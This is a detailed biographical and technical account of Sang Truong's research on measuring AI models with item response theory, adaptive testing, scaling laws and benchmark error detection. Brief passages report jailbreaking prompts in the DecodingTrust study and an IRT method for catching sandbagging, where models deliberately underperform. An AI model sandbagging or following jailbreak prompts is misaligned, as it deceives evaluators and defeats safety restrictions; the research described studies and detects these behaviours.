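# Sang T. Truong: career and research on measuring AI systems

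## Education, early research and the move to AI evaluation

Sang T. Truong is a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University who studies how to measure the abilities of AI systems. Developers mostly compare AI models by their average scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Truong treats these scores as imperfect evidence of abilities that nobody can observe directly, and analyzes them with statistical methods from educational testing. Truong does most of this work with collaborators, chiefly the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo. The two call the field AI measurement science and have written a textbook with that title.

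On a personal page current in December 2026, Truong names Koyejo and Nick Haber as advisers at the Stanford AI Lab and thanks Stanford Data Science, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and Microsoft Research for scholarships and fellowships. In a CV from early 2026, Truong expects to finish the doctorate in 2027 and lists Stanford's Graduate School of Education alongside the AI lab as a home of the project. Koyejo leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR), which draws on measurement theory for the foundations of trustworthy AI and also works on privacy, accountability and medical applications. STAIR lists sixteen PhD students, including Truong. Two others, Anka Reuel and Rylan Schaeffer, are co-authors of Truong's later papers.

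### DePauw University and the first internships

Truong came to the United States from Vietnam to study at DePauw University in Greencastle, Indiana, and graduated in 2021 with majors in computer science, economics and computational chemistry. Chemistry seems to have come first, since the earliest entries on the CV are bronze medals at a national chemistry olympiad in 2015 and 2016. In Truong's final year, DePauw awarded Truong the Ferid Murad Medal, its prize for the graduating student with the most scholarly or artistic achievements. According to DePauw University's *Truong wins Murad Medal; Bailey awarded Walker Cup*, Truong had by then published five refereed papers, spent a semester at Oxford and been admitted to PhD programs at Stanford, Cornell, Washington and Purdue.

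One of those papers is about gin rummy, a card game in which neither player sees the other's hand. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Gin Rummy Hand Evaluation*, Truong and Neller (2021) combined a neural network, random simulation of games and Bayes' rule to give each position an attacking and a defensive score. After one training cycle, their program won 55.4% of its games against a simple opponent, give or take 0.8 percentage points. Truong's co-author, Todd Neller, taught computer science at Gettysburg College.

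Truong's internships during these years were in applied statistics. In 2019, Truong built time-series models at the engine maker Cummins to help limit the economic risk of investing in emerging markets, and in 2020 worked at Community Health Network on forecasting what COVID-19 would cost the organization.

Truong's CV also lists a software engineering internship at Google in 2021. This was a place in Google Summer of Code, a program in which Google sponsors students to work on open-source software. Google Summer of Code lists the R Project for Statistical Computing as the host of the project, *Refactoring of hyperSpec R Package*. hyperSpec is an R package for reading, plotting and processing spectroscopic data. It had become hard to maintain because it depended on many other packages and carried a large amount of test data, and the project was to continue splitting it into manageable parts.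 The package's developers credit Truong and the team with "a significant overhaul".

### From learning agents to evaluation

Truong started at Stanford in 2021 and earned master's degrees there in computer science (2024) and statistics (2025). Before moving to evaluation, Truong worked on artificial agents that can plan and act in uncertain surroundings, according to an undated profile at the Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology (HCMUT). The profile lists model-based reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimization and active learning as the methods. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how its environment behaves and uses that knowledge to plan. Bayesian optimization searches for the best settings for a process that is slow or expensive to run, using results so far to estimate how untried settings would perform. In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples that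 would be most useful for a person to label.

The last two methods both address how to choose the next observation when each one uses resources. Adaptive testing, a technique in Truong's later papers, addresses the same problem with exam questions, choosing each one based on the current estimate of the test taker's ability. The move to AI evaluation was therefore perhaps a smaller change of subject than the papers' titles suggest.

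Truong's first recorded work on evaluation is *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a large project led mainly from the University of Illinois. *DecodingTrust* tested the spring 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight angles, including toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and fairness, using both ordinary prompts and prompts written to mislead the models. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard benchmarks, but it was easier to manipulate with misleading prompts, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. Toxicity scores depended heavily on the prompts used. The probability of toxic output stayed below 32% on the standard task prompts but rose to almost 100% with "jailbreaking" prompts, which are written to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Both the models and these figures are now long out of date.

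This paper won the two most prominent awards on Truong's CV. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, named it the outstanding benchmark paper of the year (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). A year later, the US National Security Agency chose it in its annual competition for scientific work on cybersecurity. Truong is eleventh of the nineteen authors (NSA, 2024) and is not among the seven marked as lead authors, so the awards are better evidence of the quality of Truong's collaborators than of an individual achievement. Koyejo, also a co-author, won a second award at the same conference with two other STAIR students, Schaeffer and Brando Miranda. Their paper argued that the "emergent abilities" of large language models, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, result from the researcher's choice of metric. Truong did not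 work on that paper, but it shows that people in the lab were already asking what a score means.

### Vietnamese language models

The first evaluation project Truong helped lead was about Vietnamese. *Crossing Linguistic Horizons* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists five equal first authors, four of them affiliated with the Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology. The team set out to build open Vietnamese models and proper tests for them, since neither existed in a satisfactory form.

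Truong explained the motive in Stanford HAI's *Improving Equity and Access to Non-English Large Language Models* (2024), an interview with both Truong and Koyejo. GPT-4 and Gemini were hard to get in Vietnam, where registration could require a US phone number and the $20 fee would buy a week or two of food. Truong worried more that a country without good models of its own would fall behind in productivity, as countries without diesel engines once had. Truong also objected that earlier evaluations of Vietnamese models had relied mostly on multiple-choice questions. In Truong's view, these did not reflect how people use the models, so the public had little reason to trust them.

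The team could not train a model from scratch, so they fine-tuned existing ones, which means training them further. Their method left the original weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added parameters. Three of the five models started from Meta's LLaMa-2, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the other two started from Mixtral and Google's Gemma. The training text came from Vietnamese Wikipedia (1 gigabyte), a news corpus (22 gigabytes) and a small collection of high-school essays.

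The team tested 14 models on ten tasks, such as summarization, translation and toxicity detection, and scored them on 31 metrics. No suitable Vietnamese data existed for mathematical and logical reasoning, so they machine-translated two English datasets. GPT-4 performed best overall, though the GPT models showed more bias than the others. The team's own models outperformed the LLaMa-2 models they were based on.

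Truong and colleagues concluded that the quality of the training data matters more than the size of the model. The evidence for this is mixed. Their 7-billion-parameter model did about as well at summarization as the 70-billion one, but it had also trained on the news corpus, and the larger model had not. This suggests that size could not make up for missing data, but either the quality or the quantity of the data could explain the result. In language modeling, the 13-billion model made fewer errors than the 70-billion one although both had trained on Wikipedia alone, so the data cannot explain that difference.

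A companion blog post, Stanford AI Lab's *Crossing Linguistic Horizons*, gives an example of what a broad average can miss. GPT-4, the best model overall, tried to write a poem in a traditional form whose stanzas have lines of seven, seven, six and eight syllables. Its second line had eight syllables instead of seven, and four other lines were also wrong. The post also notes that the original models sometimes looked safer than the fine-tuned ones on toxicity scores, perhaps because they had failed to understand the prompt and had given a vague or irrelevant reply. If so, the scores partly reflected the models' failure to understand. Truong's later research on validity, meaning whether a score measures what people take it to measure, is about problems of this kind.

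The results went onto a Vietnamese leaderboard within *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, an open-source framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). HELM runs many AI models through benchmarks in a common format, and anyone can look up individual prompts and responses on its public leaderboards. The computer scientist Percy Liang's group leads the project.

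Truong has remained interested in neglected languages. According to the CV, Truong founded a workshop series on language models for underserved communities. Truong also wrote a 2026 paper with Max Zhang, Ameen Patel and Koyejo on why safety guardrails work less well in some languages than in others. In June 2026, Apart Research's *HackTalk* put Truong on the first-day program of an online hackathon on AI safety for the Global South.

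### Preference learning, Virtue AI and Microsoft Research

Alongside these projects, Truong wrote *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) with Andy Haupt, a postdoctoral researcher at STAIR, and Koyejo. The textbook, which they continue to revise online, accompanies a Stanford course that ran each autumn from 2023 to 2025. It covers how to infer people's preferences from their choices. Chatbot developers rely on this process. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a statistical model turns many such comparisons into a score that can guide training.

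Truong did two internships in 2024. The first described here, at Emergence AI, covered efficient fine-tuning and evaluating the safety of language models. The other was at Virtue AI, where the item response theory work appears to have begun. The CV describes that internship as "reliable and efficient amortized model-based evaluation", which is almost word for word the title of the paper that followed, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Virtue AI was hardly an outside employer, since Koyejo is one of its founders, according to a Deep Learning Indaba speaker biography. The paper lists Virtue AI as an affiliation for Koyejo and another co-author, Bo Li, but lists only Stanford for Truong. Truong then did two research internships at Microsoft, in New York in 2025 and in Beijing in 2026, both on what the CV calls the "science of AI evaluation".

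Truong's advisers are Koyejo and Haber. Liang is a co-author of the 2025 paper, whose data come from HELM, and Truong lists an implementation of its method in HELM's toolkit. *DecodingTrust* (2023) thanks Liang in its acknowledgments for comments on the manuscript.

### Items, abilities and the Rasch model

The central idea of Truong's work since 2024 comes from the study of human tests. Truong and colleagues borrow that field's terms, calling each benchmark question an item and each AI model a test taker. The results form a table, called the response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A correct answer is recorded as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The matrix usually has gaps because few models have answered every item.

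Most leaderboards reduce a row of this table to its average. This is a fair comparison when the models have all answered the same items, but often they have not. Hospitals that test models on their own patient data cannot share those data for privacy reasons, so scores from different hospitals are not comparable. In security testing, attackers adjust their attacks as they go, so two models face attacks of different difficulty. The Vietnamese study had a mild form of this problem. OpenAI and Google did not release the probabilities that the information-retrieval test required, so the overall averages for GPT-4 and Gemini left out that test, while the averages for the open models included it. GPT-4's lead was wide enough that this probably did not change which model ranked first.

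Item response theory, or IRT, is a family of statistical models that explain each cell of the response matrix by the ability of the test taker and the properties of the item. The simplest of them is the Rasch model. It assigns every test taker an ability θ and every item a difficulty z, and gives the probability p of a correct answer as

p = σ(θ − z)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, that chance is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the analyst has to fix the zero point, often by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and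 standard deviation 1. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model for preference data, has the same form. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between the two answers' scores.

Take two AI models, one of ability 1 and one of ability 0, and two kinds of item, of difficulty 0 and difficulty 2. The formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

| | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 2 |
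|---|---|---|
| Model of ability 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model of ability 0 | 50% | 12% |

The stronger model will average about 64% on a benchmark of 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, but about 36% on a benchmark of 20 easy items and 80 hard ones. If one laboratory tests the stronger model only on hard items and another tests the weaker model only on easy items, the weaker model will appear better, scoring 50% to the stronger model's 27%.

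Anyone who knows the items' difficulties can remove this effect by solving the formula for ability, θ. A score of 27% on items of difficulty 2 means that θ − 2 is about −1, and a score of 73% on items of difficulty 0 means that θ is about 1. Both tests therefore give the stronger model an ability of about 1, even though their questions differ. This method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, which is not obvious for a system that may be good at arithmetic and poor at Vietnamese verse. It also requires knowing the difficulties. The traditional way to estimate them is to collect answers to every item from many test takers, which is expensive when a benchmark has hundreds of thousands of items.

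## Estimating a model's ability from fewer questions

Truong tried to cut this expense in the paper that grew out of the Virtue AI internship, which he and four co-authors presented in 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers had applied IRT to language tasks since at least 2018 and had already used it to shorten benchmarks. Truong and his colleagues added a formula that predicts a question's difficulty from its text, and a language model that writes new questions of a chosen difficulty.

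### Calibration and difficulty prediction

The data came from HELM and covered 183 AI models and 78,712 questions in 22 datasets, on subjects from school mathematics to toxic comments. Most models had answered questions from only some of the datasets, and no dataset had answers from more than 91 models.

The first step is calibration, or estimating the questions' difficulties. The models' abilities are also unknown, so the usual algorithm assumes they follow a normal distribution and starts from a guess at the difficulties. It then calculates how probable the recorded answers would be, adjusts each difficulty to make them more probable, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

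To check the result, Truong and colleagues hid a fifth of the recorded answers and tried to predict them. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Rasch model scored 0.83 when each AI model had a single ability, and 0.87 when each had a separate ability for each dataset. Much of this accuracy came from the estimates of question difficulty rather than model ability. The predictions did not improve when they added a discrimination parameter, which describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, or a parameter for lucky guesses. Truong and colleagues think they had too few AI models to estimate the extra parameters well.

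Truong and colleagues call their cheaper alternative amortized calibration. It predicts a new question's difficulty from its text alone. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to convert each question into 4,096 numbers that represent its content, then fitted a linear formula that turns these numbers into a difficulty. The predicted difficulties worked about as well as traditionally calibrated ones for predicting held-out answers and estimating abilities. The held-out answers came from the same 22 datasets, though, so questions on an unfamiliar subject might still need traditional calibration.

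### Adaptive testing

Once the difficulties are known, a tester can choose the questions that are most useful for estimating a particular model's ability. An easy question is of little use for a strong model, which will almost always get it right. Fisher information measures how useful a question is. In the Rasch model it equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the summed information from all the questions. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires 100 questions with p = 0.5, or about 278 with p = 0.9.

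After each answer, an adaptive test updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question with the highest information. In the Rasch model, this is the question whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. The test stops when the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

Truong and colleagues compared adaptive testing with random question selection on 200 simulated test takers, allowing up to 400 questions each. The target was a reliability of 95%, meaning that measurement error accounts for 5% of the variation in the estimated abilities. Adaptive testing reached the target with 50% fewer questions on average, and 82% fewer on the dataset where it helped most.

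These savings depend on the Rasch model being right, because the simulated test takers answer exactly as it predicts. Adaptive testing also reportedly reached 95% reliability after 31 questions on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formulas. Thirty-one questions can supply at most 7.75 units of information, which leaves an error variance of about 0.13. If the true abilities have a variance of 1, as the paper states, the reliability would be about 89%, and reaching 95% would take about 76 questions. Perhaps the simulation used a wider spread of abilities than the paper describes.

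There is less evidence from real models, though a test of one model on one dataset was encouraging. In a post for Stanford CRFM, Truong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out of the calibration, on a dataset of online comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection gave ability estimates closer to the full-dataset estimate than random selection did.

### Comparison with average scores

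On that same dataset, the models' Rasch abilities and average scores correlated at 0.99 and produced the same ranking. The rankings match because, when all models answer the same questions, the Rasch estimate depends only on how many each got right. IRT can improve on the average only when models answer different questions.

To test this case, Truong and colleagues scored a model on 50 questions and used the score to predict its answers to 50 others. Predictions from the Rasch score had an average AUC of 0.78, against 0.5 for predictions from the average score. The comparison is uneven because the average score gives every question the same prediction, which cannot rank them, so its AUC has to be about 0.5. The Rasch prediction also uses question difficulties learned from other models' answers. The result mostly shows that questions that are hard for some models are hard for others too.

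A more convincing experiment recreated the problem of the two laboratories described earlier, using real answers. Truong and colleagues left one model out of the calibration and scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of a dataset, each with 100 questions. The average scores formed two separate clusters, and neither included the model's score on the full dataset. The Rasch estimates did include the ability estimated from the full dataset.

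Truong and colleagues also used the method to follow the safety of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They dated version 0125 to January 2023 and concluded that safety had improved until June 2023 and then dropped in November. The announcement of that version, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), dates from January 25, 2024, a year later. In the correct order, the estimates are:

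| Version | Release | Ability | Chance of a safe response at difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 0613 | June 2023 | 0.99 | 73% |
| 1106 | November 2023 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0125 | January 2024 | −0.63 | 35% |

The ability estimates stand, but the trend changes. The early improvement shrinks to a small rise between March and June, followed by two falls instead of one.

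### Generating new questions

Adaptive testing works best with a large question bank, since the tester needs questions close in difficulty to every possible ability. On AIR-Bench, a bank of 50 questions was too small to reach the reliability target. Truong and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B to write questions. They fine-tuned it on existing questions labeled with their predicted difficulties, then used reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer a new question's predicted difficulty came to the target. For each question, they generate 64 candidates and use the difficulty formula to select the one closest to the target.

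The selected questions missed their target difficulty by only 0.12 to 0.15 on average, but Truong and colleagues used the same formula to train the generator, choose the questions and measure the error. For a more informative check, they generated two banks of 1,000 AIR-Bench questions and collected real answers from 35 models. For the eight models left out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated fairly strongly (0.81) with those from the original questions, though eight models is a small sample.

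The published samples vary in quality. One dates the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers to March 2008, six months too early, and others repeat the same sentence many times. Truong and colleagues consider human review essential.

### Forecasting larger models

In the 2025 paper, Truong and colleagues also predicted the abilities of 77 models with known training compute from that compute alone. Using these abilities, the Rasch model had an AUC of 0.82 on held-out models and questions. The Rasch model's predictions also depend heavily on question difficulty, so this was only weak evidence that compute determines ability, but it suggested a use for IRT in scaling laws, which the next paper developed.

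A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that go into it. Developers use scaling laws to make choices about a large model, such as which training data to use, by training small ones first. The usual approach predicts the model's loss (its error in predicting text) from compute, and then predicts the benchmark score from the loss. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, replaced the loss with ability:

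θ = a · log(compute) + b

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same amount to ability. The predicted benchmark score is the average chance of success at that ability over all the questions. This version of IRT also multiplies θ − z by each question's discrimination.

Separating abilities from difficulties also reduces the number of unknowns. The response matrix for M models and N questions has M × N cells, but the Rasch model describes it with only M abilities and N difficulties. The study used 6,612 checkpoints, saved copies of models at different stages of training, and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. That makes about 249 million cells but only 44,294 abilities and difficulties. The actual number of unknowns is somewhat higher because Truong and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and a discrimination for each question.

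#### Probabilities instead of right and wrong answers

A language model gives more information than a human test taker, because a researcher can read the probability it assigns to the correct choice or ask it the same question thousands of times. Truong and colleagues' Beta-IRT uses these probabilities directly. It keeps the IRT formula for the expected value and assumes that the observed probabilities follow a beta distribution with that mean. The beta distribution is a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1.

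In a simulation with 100 questions, Beta-IRT recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two test takers, whereas right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 test takers. But nearly all the simulated probabilities were within 0.02 of the true ones, and with data this clean the difficulties follow almost directly from the formula. Real models may not fit the curve as closely. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), which combines probabilities with right-or-wrong answers in one IRT model, also relies on simulated noise and states that the noise level is a design choice, not a measurement of real systems.

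#### Results and the 50-question claim

For the main test, Truong and colleagues used models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. They calibrated the questions on five mixtures, then tried to use smaller models to predict how the other 20 would rank at 1 billion parameters. They scored the forecast by the share of pairs of mixtures it put in the right order.

Beta-IRT did better than the other methods on four of the ten benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA. On ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, it tied with the traditional method when that method also used probabilities. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no trend that developers could use to forecast performance. Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to questions that are too alike, which they regard as a flaw of the benchmarks. Question difficulty on BoolQ had a standard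 deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

The abstract gives the number of questions needed as 50 per benchmark, "a 99.9% reduction", but these two figures are inconsistent. Ten benchmarks at 50 questions each make 500 questions out of 37,682, a reduction of 98.7%. A 99.9% reduction would require 50 questions in total, which is how one passage in the paper describes it. The description of the experiment says 50 per benchmark, and this must be right, because the model's ability was estimated separately for each benchmark. The abstract in the ICML record of *Item Response Scaling Laws* omits both figures. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) repeats "as few as 50 questions" without specifying that this is per benchmark.

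The saving also applies only after calibration. Models trained on five of the 25 data mixtures answered every question, so the whole procedure used roughly a fifth of the possible answers. Later studies could reuse the question difficulties and avoid most of that testing. They would still have to train the small models, since the method only reduces testing.

Ability estimated from easy questions also predicted performance on hard ones. Truong and colleagues estimated ability on the easier half of a benchmark and predicted the scaling curve for the harder half without using any answers to the harder questions. They did the same with ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions, where the estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.99.

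A smaller study applied IRT to repeated attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a question in one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance. Such a small p is hard to estimate directly, because 50 tries will more often than not produce no success. IRT helps by using other models' results to estimate the question's difficulty. In a test with 12 models, 120 questions and a budget of 50 tries per question, IRT estimated how success grows with more tries more accurately than the traditional method for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. But Truong and colleagues removed the questions that models almost never solved, which strongly affect that growth. They describe the results as preliminary.

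### Objections to IRT for AI models

Psychologists developed the standard IRT tools for large groups of people taking fairly short tests. AI benchmarks test few models on far more questions, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a normal distribution. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

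This is directly relevant to Truong's 2025 paper, which assumed normally distributed abilities and had only 40 to 91 models per dataset. Many of those models were closely related, such as the four versions of GPT-3.5. Truong and Koyejo do not seem to have published a direct reply, but their papers contain partial answers. They chose the simple Rasch model in 2025 because they had few test takers, and Beta-IRT is an attempt to get more information from each one. Jiang and two of the other critics also worked with Truong and Koyejo on *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which treats IRT as a basic tool for checking benchmark questions.

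*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on questions with different discrimination. Someone who takes "ability" to mean accuracy could then misread the results. The Rasch model avoids this problem when models answer the same questions, because it treats all questions as equally discriminating. The version in the scaling paper lets discrimination vary, so the problem can still occur there.

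The most basic doubt is whether the estimated ability reflects anything more than the language model's size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, criticizes two earlier approaches by other researchers. Statistical models borrowed from psychology leave out the language model's size, so the "capabilities" they find are often just size. Scaling-law models leave out measurement error, so they fit the particular benchmarks too closely. Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model where size influences capabilities, capabilities influence scores, and scores include measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach did.

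In Truong's scaling paper, compute similarly influences ability, and ability influences the chance of each answer. The paper also allows different data mixtures to have different abilities at the same compute, and its main test is to rank those mixtures, so ability in this model cannot be size alone. Kearns's objection applies more to the evidence that abilities carry over between benchmarks. The checkpoints ranged from tiny to fairly large, and any two benchmarks that improve with size will correlate strongly across such a range. A better test would compare models of the same size.

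### Use by other researchers

Truong and colleagues have published the question difficulties for all 22 datasets, and their adaptive test is part of the HELM software. The test may not be used much on HELM's own leaderboards, though. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the project went into maintenance mode in June 2026, volunteers look after the software, and no new official evaluations are planned.

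The use of IRT is spreading, including in AI safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. They also used IRT to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. When they prompted models to fail only certain kinds of question, they detected 90% of the cases from the unusual pattern of answers, but also flagged 10% of honest runs. Models trained to hide their abilities would probably be harder to catch. Their summary of earlier work includes several other IRT projects but not Truong's, so they may have arrived at the approach separately.

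They also found that one number was not enough to describe safety. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so high scores on one benchmark tended to come with low scores on another. Three separate abilities, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. BenchMIRT, a version of IRT from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, similarly estimates several capabilities from the same set of questions.

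## Finding faulty questions and checking what benchmarks measure

Adaptive testing and scaling forecasts both assume that a benchmark's questions are sound. If an answer key is wrong, even an efficient test can give a misleading score. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and nine colleagues (2025) used patterns of right and wrong answers to find questions that deserve a second look. They looked for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, and grading software that rejects correct answers. Finding these faults by hand is slow. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and a reviewer can spot grading faults only by reading the models' answers as well as the questions.

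### From total scores to suspicious questions

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its total score. They assume that the total contains all the information about ability in the model's answers, so two models with the same total have the same estimated ability, whichever questions each got right. They also assume that, for a model of a given ability, success on one question does not change the chance of success on another.

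If two sets of answers match except that one has question A right and B wrong and the other has A wrong and B right, their totals are equal. The ratio of their probabilities therefore cannot depend on ability, or the answers would contain information about ability that the total leaves out. This ratio is the odds of success on A divided by the odds of success on B. Since it is the same at every ability, the log-odds of the two questions always differ by the same amount, their difference in difficulty, which gives the Rasch model.

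In the Rasch model, a more able AI model has a better chance of answering every question correctly. Across a group of AI models, no two questions should therefore correlate negatively except by chance. If a question correlates negatively with the rest, the question or the assumptions are faulty, and an expert should review the question. This check works for any statistical model in which the chance of success rises with a single ability.

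The safety benchmark AIR-Bench, for example, includes a slang-filled request for a scheming graphic-novel character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and the question tests whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote stories about actual birds and got better safety scores than models that understood the request.

Another example comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. The question asks how many dollars Peter spends if he buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The grading software accepted $7 but rejected $7.00, so it marked models wrong for writing the total with two decimal places, the format the question uses for its prices.

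### Reviewing nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues took the answers of 40 to 91 models per benchmark from HELM and ranked the questions by their average correlation with the other questions. People with relevant expertise then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. Four of the nine are parts of MMLU, and the others are GSM8K, AIR-Bench, ThaiExam, MedQA (medical board exams) and OpenBookQA (common-sense questions). The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and one of AIR-Bench's original authors.

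Precision, the share of flagged questions that reviewers confirmed as faulty, reached 84% (42 of 50) on the benchmark where it was highest. Without a review of 50 randomly chosen questions for comparison, it is hard to tell how much the statistics contributed. On GSM8K, about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, so a random choice would also have found quite a few.

Firmer evidence comes from an earlier revision of GSM8K, in which Joshua Vendrow and colleagues had marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or as having wrong answers in the key. Truong's statistics identified these questions faster than two simpler measures did, including the one Vendrow's team had used. The reviewer also found 16 faulty questions that Vendrow's team had missed. Some may be grading faults, which the team did not look for.

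Other benchmarks had different problems. An MMLU econometrics question refers to "question 21", which the model never sees. In ThaiExam, software that converted a scanned exam to text misread the Thai numeral seven as three, which removed the correct answer from the options. In another ThaiExam question, a doctor is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone should stand still. The answer marked correct is to keep running but take a route where nobody will see.

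To save reviewers' time, Truong and colleagues also tried an AI judge. They gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, with the answer keys and some models' answers, and asked it to identify faulty questions and explain why they were faulty. They report a precision of 98%, but if only about 30 questions were faulty, this cannot be precision in the usual sense, because a single false alarm would lower it from 100% to below 97%. The figure may be the share of all 100 questions that the judge classified correctly. About 28 of the 30 faults were in HELM's grading, so another grader might have avoided them without any change to the questions.

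A sound question can correlate negatively with others because it may test a different skill, and models that are good at one skill can be bad at another. For example, the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones could easily produce negative correlations between sound questions. Expert review is essential because deleting every flagged question would make a benchmark narrower. The method can also miss faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong and every model gives the right answer, they all score zero, and the question's correlation with other questions can't be calculated.

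The method also needs many different models, so it is limited by the same shortage of test takers that weakens IRT estimates. On GSM8K, precision rose as Truong and colleagues added more models and more developers. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Their own data for AIR-Bench and ThaiExam include only 41 and 40 models.

Stanford's press coverage exaggerated the scope of the study, which examined questions in nine benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reported that the team had examined "thousands of benchmarks" and found up to one in twenty invalid, and Stanford News' *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* repeated this. As the researchers' post for the Stanford AI Lab explains, the 5% figure is an estimate from earlier research of the share of faulty questions in GSM8K alone. Even this figure is doubtful,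 because the post equates it with 88 questions, which is almost 9% of the 997 in the study. The HAI article also gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, when it was the highest of the nine results.

Koyejo told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers' reaction had been "mixed". Most agree that benchmarks should be more reliable but are reluctant to commit to maintaining them.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

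A benchmark can have flawless questions and still measure the wrong thing. In the conclusion of AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo call validity "the hard part" because no purely statistical procedure can establish it. Statistics can still reveal reasons to doubt that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and several of Truong's joint papers from 2026 use them for this.

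The broadest of these is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Meera Desai of the University of Michigan led the study, and Truong is second of eleven authors. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as avoiding bias. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar and four on which formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

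They applied two checks from the social sciences to the remaining 48. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and benchmarks of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). Many safety benchmarks failed the first check. Rankings from two bias benchmarks, or from two refusal benchmarks, often had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks did well on the first check but poorly on the second, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as much as with one another.

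The answers to individual questions showed a similar pattern. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted the Rasch model once with a shared ability and once with separate abilities, then predicted hidden answers. Among pairs of the same concept, separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The largest gain, 0.062, was for pairs that combined a refusal benchmark with one for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

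These results do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so size alone could produce much of the agreement, as in Truong's scaling study. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability. Weak agreement also does not prove that safety benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviors.

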